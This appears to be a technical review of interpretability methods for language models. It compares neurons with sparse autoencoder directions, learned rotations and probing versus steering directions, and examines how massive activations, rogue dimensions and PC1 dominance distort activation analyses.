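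In a residual stream, the best correlation with a linguistic property differs by roughly 0.02 to 0.05 between stored coordinates and randomly rotated axes. A direction fitted to the labels reaches a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8. But few analysts would consider using random axes. They usually choose between stored coordinates and directions computed from the data, such as principal components or sparse autoencoder directions, and a basis that does better than random rotations could still do worse than either of these.

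## Head-to-head studies of neurons and components

An analyst choosing between neurons and directions fitted to the data needs studies that apply both to the same task. The most useful ones also include interventions, changing the chosen units while the network runs to check whether the output changes as expected.

### Neurons against sparse autoencoder directions

Arora and colleagues found that SAE directions lose most of their advantage over neurons in finding small circuits when the neurons are recorded from the MLP activations instead of the MLP outputs. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for most of a network's performance on one task. Earlier studies had found much smaller circuits with SAE directions than with neurons, which seemed to support the view of many researchers that single neurons are a poor basis for explaining what a language model does. But those studies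 took their "neurons" from the MLP outputs, after the output projection has mixed the real neurons together.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should continue with "have", not "has". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject's number is switched. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The outcome $m$ is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

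To test a circuit $C$, the researchers replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset and let the rest of the network run normally. This is called mean ablation. Let $m(C)$ be the average outcome when only the circuit is left intact, $m(\overline{C})$ the outcome when only the circuit is ablated, $m(M)$ the outcome for the untouched model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the outcome when every unit is ablated. Then

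$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. For example, if the untouched model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.6 and the model without the circuit scores 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Both measures are necessary because a network may have two separate groups of neurons that can each do the task. Either group alone then has a faithfulness near 1, but ablating it changes little, so its completeness is also near 1.

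At similar scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With an improved method for choosing the units, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE directions. Each neuron counts once per token position, so even a five-word sentence has more than two million candidates. The hundredfold difference also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and results for the 9B version were similar.

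### Recording site and attribution method

The hundredfold difference comes from the recording site, since it appeared before the researchers changed the method for choosing units. The comparison is also fair because both kinds of circuit have the same $m(M)$ and $m(\varnothing)$. The MLP output is a linear function of the activations, so setting all the activations to their means has the same effect as setting all the outputs to their means.

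The site matters so much because the output projection spreads each neuron's effect over many coordinates. Suppose a single neuron produces the whole preference for "have", and its column of the projection matrix spreads this effect evenly over the 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit in the activations then needs only one unit, while a circuit in the outputs needs about 3,700 to keep 90% of the effect. Real effects are less even than this, but Arora and colleagues found that a few MLP activations stand out more strongly than any MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis. Llama also has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, and this finer division of the same computation may allow more selective circuits. Rotating the MLP activations at random and tracing the circuits again would separate the two explanations.

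The choice of units within a site depends on an attribution score, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the outcome. The researchers ranked all units by this score and kept the top $k$. They began with integrated gradients, a standard method. If a unit has the value $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on its partner, its score is

$$(v-v')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v'+\frac{i}{n}(v-v')}$$

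The method moves the unit from one value to the other in $n$ steps (here 10), averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance. Averaging helps when a response levels off. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for every unit of $v$ up to 2 and is flat after that. Between $v'=0$ and $v=4$ the true change is 2, but the gradient at $v=4$ is zero, so using that gradient alone would give an estimated effect of zero. The average gradient is about 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the correct change of 2.

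With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE directions. RelP, the improved method, closed the gap. It calculates gradients on a simplified copy of the network in which each nonlinear step becomes multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input, so one backward pass is enough. Llama's MLPs also multiply two computed numbers together, and multiplying each number by its gradient would count their contribution twice. For 2 and 3, this would give 2·3 + 3·2 = 12 instead of 6, so RelP halves the gradient. RelP uses the simplified copy only to choose units, and all the tests of faithfulness and completeness used the original model.

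The result that neurons match SAE directions depends partly on the attribution method. RelP improved the results for neurons a lot and for SAEs trained on MLP outputs slightly, but it didn't improve them for SAEs trained on the residual stream. It also did no better than an older gradient method on a benchmark of larger components, such as whole attention heads, where both had an average error of 0.08. The SAE circuits also had an advantage, because the researchers allowed the SAE's error term into the circuit as an extra unit, although nobody knows what it represents.

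A small circuit may still be hard for people to understand. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds positively to the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Another has an automatic description that mentions the Portuguese word "podem", but on closer inspection it mainly activates negatively on plural English subjects. Both neurons are relevant to agreement but also respond to other things.

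The same paper tests the chat version of the model on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The single-neuron result is stronger because the groups came from a hand-picked tenth of the circuit.

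### Learned rotations against neuron-aligned groups

The agreement experiment tests whether a set of neurons can sustain a behaviour. A harder test is whether part of a layer holds one specific intermediate result that can be replaced without disturbing anything else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this test to compare neurons with learned directions in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and the learned directions did clearly better.

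They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. We can test whether it stores $p$ in $h_1$ by running it on (0, 1) but replacing $h_1$ with 0.60, its value on (1, 1). If $h_1$ held $p$, the network would output "true", as it does when both inputs are 1. Instead the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly $p$ and $q$, and replacing the first one correctly changes the output to "true".

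This replacement is called an interchange intervention. The paper introduces distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to search for the best rotation $R$ and leaves the network unchanged. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activation vectors, copies a chosen block of coordinates from one to the other, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the proportion of replacements after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts.

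One experiment used a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. The other experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The natural algorithm for this task checks whether one word implies the other ("taxi" implies "car") and whether the sentence contains a negation. Of the two neuron-aligned baselines, one rounds the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single coordinates, and the other tries blocks of neighbouring coordinates. A score of about 0.5 is chance.

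| Task and layer | Proposed contents | Learned rotation | Rounded to single coordinates | Best block of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects, layer 1 | Equality of each pair | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of objects, layer 1 | Equality of the left pair only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Pairs of objects, layer 1 | Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Sentences, BERT layer 9 | Word relation and negation | 1.00 | 0.51 | not usable |
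| Sentences, BERT layer 9 | Word relation only | 1.00 | 0.47 | not usable |

(The block scores printed for BERT repeat the ones for the first experiment digit for digit, which is almost certainly a mistake.)

In the first layer, the values come out of a ReLU, so the coordinates are neurons in the narrow sense. Even with this privileged basis, the equalities did not each have their own neurons.

The comparison in the table favours the rotation, though, because it was optimised for the test and neither baseline was. The block search covered only a handful of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and since the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, related neurons need not be neighbours. A search over freely chosen groups of neurons might have done much better. The scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation.

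Geiger and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks to check whether it could create the structure it appeared to find. It failed on small networks but began to succeed once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The networks trained to compare pairs were small, so their perfect score is good evidence that they had learned the structure. BERT's perfect score is harder to interpret because its layer has 768 coordinates, and a rotation of that size has almost 300,000 adjustable angles.

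A perfect score also may not show what a direction contains. When a second learned rotation split BERT's "word relation" further, half of the coordinates stored the identity of a single word, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side instead of computing their relation. The same check on the equality network scored at chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

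These findings are consistent with the agreement results because the two tests have different requirements. In the "p and q" network, the two hidden neurons together make a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but neither holds $p$ or $q$. A small set of neurons can locate a computation even when the intermediate results lie along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

### Ranking neurons

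Research on single neurons predates both of these studies. Much of it ranks neurons by how closely they relate to a label, a problem that Antverg and Belinkov studied in 2021. In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues published case studies using a related method, sparse probing, which fits a linear probe limited to a few neurons. Arora and colleagues note that although this work used MLP activations, later studies of circuits left them out of their comparisons.

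Ranking and sparse probing can select different neurons when neurons share noise, because the probe may give a large weight to a neuron that is unrelated to the label. Suppose neuron 1's activation is on average 2 higher on sport texts than on others, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. Neuron 2 is unrelated to sport but has the same noise, plus a small error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Neuron 1 has an effect size of only 0.4, and neuron 2 comes last in any ranking. But subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels the shared noise and raises the effect size to 4, so a probe restricted to two neurons would use both, with almost equal and opposite weights.

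A recent example of ranking is the study by Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help to predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, kept the top 5% in each layer for every sentence, and counted how often each neuron appeared before each part of speech. From each layer they took the 100 most frequent neurons for each of the four categories. Then they applied a chi-squared test to each neuron's four counts $O_i$, with $E_i$ the counts expected if the neuron had no preference:

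$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

They report that a classifier can reliably predict the part of speech in new sentences based on which of these neurons are among the top contributors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because up to 20 neurons per layer would pass the 5% threshold by chance. More seriously, a contribution score is calculated from the word the model is about to output, so the classifier's input already depends on the answer. The study also doesn't compare neurons with components, so it can't show whether neurons are the right unit.

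### From components back to neurons

Some researchers use components to find neurons, as Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) did for semantic roles in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, and recorded their MLP activations while the models processed questions about these roles.

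They first ran a principal component analysis on the activations. For each component, they then tested whether its average value differs between roles. The F-statistic for this compares the variation between the $G$ roles with the variation within them:

$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{z}_g-\bar{z})^2/(G-1)}{\sum_g\sum_i(z_{gi}-\bar{z}_g)^2/(n-G)}$$

Here $z_{gi}$ is the component's value on example $i$ of role $g$, $\bar{z}_g$ is the average for that role, $\bar{z}$ is the overall average, and $n_g$ and $n$ are the numbers of examples. For every component with $p < 0.0001$, they took the five neurons with the largest loadings (the neurons' weights in the component), keeping at most 20 neurons per layer. They then set the weights of a role's neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model on the questions, and measured the change in its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on that role.

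| Role | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and hinder larger ones, while time neurons matter at every size. The results are too fragile to support this, because each comes from a single training run and the scores were very low before any ablation. On the examples used here, the largest model scored 5.4% overall without ablation, compared with 65.8% in the paper's main test. Several location scores were already zero, so they could not fall. The time and agent figures are all consistent with whole numbers of answers out of 41 and 104. If those are the sizes of the test sets, each drop for time neurons amounts to one or two answers.

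The replications in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, are better because the researchers repeated the test five times, skipped the retraining, and compared the result with ablating random neurons. Ablating agent neurons lowered the agent score by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 model and by 0.8 in the larger one. In Pythia, the changes were −8.3, −1.5 and +0.5 points as model size increased. Ablating random neurons changed almost nothing. So the method finds neurons that matter in small models, and their importance shrinks with size. But the +0.5 change in the largest Pythia model has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is no evidence that agent neurons become harmful. Ablating time neurons also had less consistent effects than in the first experiment, with a drop of only 0.5 points in the smaller GPT-2 model.

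One explanation for the shrinking effect is that five neurons represent a component less accurately as layers get wider. If a component's loadings over 1,024 neurons follow a bell curve, the five largest account for only about 5% of its squared weight, so a direction built from them has a cosine of roughly 0.2 with the full component. The MLP layers of the four models trained for the study range from 512 to 3,072 neurons, so keeping five per component discards more in the larger models. Those models may store roles just as systematically as the smaller ones but spread them over more neurons.

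Selecting neurons by loading may also miss the ones responsible for most of the difference between roles, since those neurons might have small loadings. A large loading means that a neuron accounts for much of the component's variation, which may have little to do with that difference. Ablating the neurons also removes everything else they do. The researchers did not ablate the components themselves and compare the two effects, so they could not measure what is lost in going from components back to neurons.

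### The best probe and the best steering direction

Directions computed from labels also differ from one another. Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering, adding it to the model's activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction is best for both probing and steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B), using the residual stream somewhat before the middle of each model.

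They compared a whole range of directions instead of two or three candidates. Let $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the difference between the class means, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the classes, and $I$ the identity matrix. Each direction is

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that avoids the noisy parts of the space, as a good classifier does. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Ridge regression gives the same directions at different penalties, so the experiment extends the comparison by Emneby and colleagues, in which a ridge probe could change a model's answers but a probe without a penalty could not. Activation sizes differ greatly between models, so the researchers measured $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within a class.

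For probing, they measured how often a direction ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For steering, they measured how far pushing along a direction moved the model towards the true answer or towards positive words. A stronger push always does more, so they compared directions at push strengths that caused the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences.

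Probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Probing worked best at a smaller $\lambda$ than steering for both properties in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers repeated the test at ten depths. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ was far better than the difference of means at telling true answers from false ones, but had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect.

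The best direction for steering is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but the researchers had fitted the directions on longer texts than the ones they steered. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite effect, and the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ now steered 30% better than the difference of means. The best steering direction still lay beyond the best probe in all six combinations, so the separation between them is much better established than any rule for choosing a steering direction.

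The two uses also differ in how well a direction transfers between models. The researchers fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text and used it to carry the directions across. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases overlap heavily because they come from only three models, and nine were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

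### Why prediction and control differ

The example of the two noisy neurons shows how this can happen. Sport and other texts differ only on neuron 1, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe is close to (0.71, −0.71), because subtracting neuron 2 cancels the noise. If the later layers read only neuron 1, a push of length 1 along the difference of means moves the output by 1, while the same push along the probe moves it by only 0.71. The push along the probe also lowers neuron 2, which has no effect on the topic and may disturb something else.

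A unit can predict a label perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output, either because later layers do not use it or because it is a by-product of the computation that produces the output. This is the usual argument for intervening on units.

But interventions also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose the later layers subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, as the probe does. A push along the probe direction then moves the output by 1.41, and a push along the difference of means moves it by only 1, which reverses the order. Sadeghi and Becker found that a simple model, in which only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means has any effect, predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. This suggests the first version is closer to what happens in the models they studied. But the simple model underestimated the effect of some intermediate directions, so other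 parts of the push must sometimes contribute.

A failed intervention is therefore ambiguous. In the network of Geiger and colleagues that computes "p and q", replacing a neuron gives the wrong answer, while replacing a rotated coordinate gives the right one. An analyst who tried only neurons would conclude that the network doesn't represent its inputs separately. The type of intervention matters too. A model retrained after an ablation can learn to do without the missing neurons, which makes neurons it normally relies on look unimportant.

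## Reanalyses: what centring, scaling and token exclusion change

Centring or rescaling a language model's activations, or leaving out some tokens, can change a result a great deal even when the model, texts and test stay the same. This is because a few coordinates and a few tokens have values hundreds of times larger than the rest.

### Rogue coordinates

Around 2020, researchers noticed that any two words had very similar vectors in the later layers of language models, often with cosines close to 1, and that the similarities between words agreed poorly with human judgements. These layers therefore seemed to represent word meaning badly. Timkey and van Schijndel traced both results to a handful of coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions.

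Researchers ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which each represent a token with 768 coordinates. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity between the paired tokens. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the total. In the two layers of each model with the highest average cosine similarity, the top three coordinates supplied at least 80%, and in XLNet a single coordinate supplied 99%. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied more than about 11%.

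In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors with typical values would have a cosine of about 0.99 whatever the other 767 coordinates contained.

A coordinate that is always large raises every cosine by about the same amount, so the ranking of pairs could still reflect the rest of the vector. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's layer 12. For Word2Vec, the figure was 99.8%. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer shown, which may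 be a mistake.

Next they averaged each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences and compared the cosines with human similarity ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising the coordinates before computing the cosines improved the agreement in every model, apart from some early layers of BERT. The last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, so the apparent loss of word meaning came mostly from how similarity was measured.

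Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also vary a lot from token to token. Subtracting the mean and then removing the first seven principal components generally worked, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A rogue coordinate can be large on every token, whereas massive activations occur in only a few coordinates and on only a few tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing definition, under which a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. These activations usually occur on the first token, but they can also occur on punctuation and words such as "and" or "of".

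Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to one early layer. In that layer, the normalisation step and the MLP together enlarge the first token's vector by a factor of several hundred. The vector then stays almost unchanged in the residual stream through the middle layers, and it points in nearly the same direction for every text.

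Massive activations are closely connected with attention sinks. An attention head gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and these weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. In trained models, most of the weight then often goes to the first token, which is called the attention sink. The head copies almost nothing from that token, so it is nearly switched off. Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations.

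### How a few tokens take over PC1

Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens all lie at a distance $D$ from the rest in the same direction, and the variance from everything else adds up to $V$. The variance along that direction is $p(1-p)D^2$, so PC1's share of the total is about

$$w = \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2 + V}$$

With $p = 0.014$, $D = 3{,}000$ and $V = 4{,}000$, which are close to the values in GPT-2's middle layer, $w$ is 97%. One token in 70 is therefore enough to determine PC1, which mostly separates first tokens from the others. Centring doesn't help, because it shifts every vector by the same amount and leaves the distance of 3,000 unchanged.

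Leaving out the first token often helps. In their preprint *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) recomputed PC1's share of the variance after dropping tokens from the same recordings. They also ran two models without the BOS token that the tokeniser normally adds.

| Model | BOS token | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
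| GPT-2 | default | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | default (added) | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | omitted | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | default | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | default | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | default (added) | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | omitted | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position therefore works well for Llama only if the input begins with a BOS token. Without one, some later tokens evidently have massive activations too. The same seems to be true of Qwen and Pythia under their default settings. In Gemma, PC1's dominance comes almost entirely from the BOS token, and changing one tokeniser setting cuts PC1's share from 77% to 9%. Dropping the first position probably had little effect in Gemma because padding had moved the BOS token later in many inputs. With a longer context limit, dropping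 the first position did not change PC1's share in Gemma.

PC1's share of the variance also depends on the length of the text chunks. If each chunk contains about the same number of massive tokens, longer chunks make those tokens rarer and $p$ smaller. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance fell by factors of 3.5 and 14 when the chunks became 4 and 16 times as long, much as the formula predicts.

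PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In recordings of shorter texts, PC1 held 5% of the variance in Pythia-160M's embeddings, over 90% in layers 3 to 7, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it held at most about 5% in any layer. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different PC1s if they use different layers, chunk lengths or tokeniser settings.

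### Important but irreproducible SAE directions

Delisle and Tan mainly study how a dominant PC1 affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained several SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten models, with different random starts and at most 64 active directions per token. They ranked each SAE's directions by importance, measured by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they set a direction's activation to zero. They counted a direction as shared if the SAE from another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

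In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important directions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 directions drawn at random. In the five most affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match on average.

Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 from the activations, trained new SAEs on what was left, and added PC1 back before passing the result to the language model. They call this a bypass. In the models where the top 50 had been less reproducible than average, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The table below also includes a simpler remedy, which keeps the original SAE and excludes directions with a noticeable PC1 component from the ranking.

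| Model | All directions shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50, PC1 bypassed | Top 50, PC1-aligned directions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 92% |

Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 accounts for only about 70% of the variance, did not have this problem to begin with. Across the ten models, sharing among the top 50 fell as PC1 accounted for more of the variance, with a correlation of −0.93.

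The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and a first token has the value 3,000 on it. The SAE can use the single direction (1, 0) with a weight of 3,000. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with a weight of 2,500 each, because the sideways parts cancel:

$$2{,}500\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 2{,}500\,(0.6,\,-0.8) = (3{,}000,\,0)$$

Other pairs work just as well, and limiting the number of active directions doesn't favour any of them, so each training run produces its own set. Zeroing one direction in the pair leaves (1,500, −2,000), which has a large sideways error that never occurs in normal use. Each direction therefore looks very important, even though its sideways part only cancels the other's.

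Delisle and Tan tested this account by removing the sideways part of each top direction and leaving the PC1 part in place. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four of the affected models, and 71–78% in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They also added a penalty on the size of the weights, which favours the single direction because it needs a total weight of 3,000, while the pair needs 5,000. Sharing among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. But in a second GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings and the same nominal penalty, the SAE collapsed and used almost no directions.

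Token exclusion alone can change the results. Delisle and Tan left GPT-2's SAEs unchanged but excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking, and sharing among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70%.

The reversal also depends on how the analyst measures importance. Replacing an activation with its average gave much the same result as setting it to zero. But when Delisle and Tan replaced only non-zero activations, using other non-zero values of the same direction, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 directions and 96.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's were shared without any bypass. For Pythia-1.4B, the figure was still only 27.5%. So for some models, the directions ranked most important are those that do the most damage when set to zero on a token where they are normally huge. Removing PC1 had little effect on the general instability of SAEs, since the share of all directions that recur in GPT-2 went from 47%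 to 44%.

The choice of ranking affects steering. Delisle and Tan picked five directions from the top 50 and tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded PC1-aligned directions, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively, and stronger edits raised this to between 47% and 73%. Neither ranking worked in Pythia-160M, and both worked equally well in Gemma-2-2B.

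### 99.96% explained, 33% missing

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much activation variance it explains. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared sizes of the two parts add up. With $w$ as PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

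$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen, $w$ is 0.99888, so out of 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along PC1 and 112 lie elsewhere. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Of the other 112 units, the SAE misses 37, which is 33% of them but only 0.037% of the total. The usual score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$, which is 890 for Qwen, 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B.

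This part of the paper is better supported than the ranking of directions, because it follows from the definition of variance and the measured values agree with the formula to within 0.2%. It also applies to any other method scored by total variance.

Other kinds of preprocessing change the picture in different ways. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B after several treatments and undid each treatment before measuring the error on all tokens:

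| Treatment before training | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside PC1 unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.040% | 32% |
| Centring, PC1 bypassed | 0.025% | 20% |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 20% |
| Normalising each token's vector | 0.059% | 47% |

In Qwen, whitening more than doubles the total error, but it does as well as the bypass when PC1 is excluded. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed the error outside PC1 by less than 2% either way, so its benefit in Qwen may not carry over to models with a less extreme PC1. The bypass also reduced the error outside PC1 far more in Qwen (34% in the main test) than in the other models (1–5%).

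Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, shows how much a few tokens can affect a score. Its developers excluded tokens with extreme values from the training data. For one SAE in layer 18, the unexplained variance was 15% over all tokens and 28% after Delisle and Tan dropped the largest 0.8% of tokens. The SAE scored better when the tokens it had never been trained on were included, because they add a lot of variance along PC1 and the SAE reproduces most of it. Outside PC1, its error on the full set was almost 16 times the variance to be explained.

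Standardising with the first tokens included can nearly remove a coordinate from comparisons between ordinary tokens. In the GPT-2-like example above, suppose the distance of 3,000 lies on a single coordinate. The first tokens then give that coordinate a standard deviation of about 350. If ordinary tokens vary by about 5 on it, dividing by 350 shrinks their variation to 0.014, and the coordinate contributes almost nothing to any cosine between them. Dropping the first tokens before standardising avoids this.

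### Compression valleys

Massive activations also explain much of the compression valley, a sharp dip that several studies had found in how evenly activations spread over different directions in the middle layers of language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show that a single token with very large activations is enough to produce the dip. One explanation proposed earlier was that the model discards irrelevant information in these layers.

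The usual measure is an entropy. Let $\sigma_j$ be the singular values of the table of activations for one text, with tokens as rows and no centring. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared size of the activations along one direction, and

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is zero when all vectors lie along one line and high when they spread over many directions. No direction can have a larger squared size than the one belonging to $\sigma_1$, so the direction of the first token's vector $\mathbf{x}_0$ sets a lower limit:

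$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; \lVert\mathbf{x}_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. Suppose 99 tokens have length 10 and point in 99 perpendicular directions. Their entropy is $\log_2 99$, or 6.6 bits. If we add one token of length 1,000, that token accounts for 99% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits, although the other 99 vectors are as varied as before.

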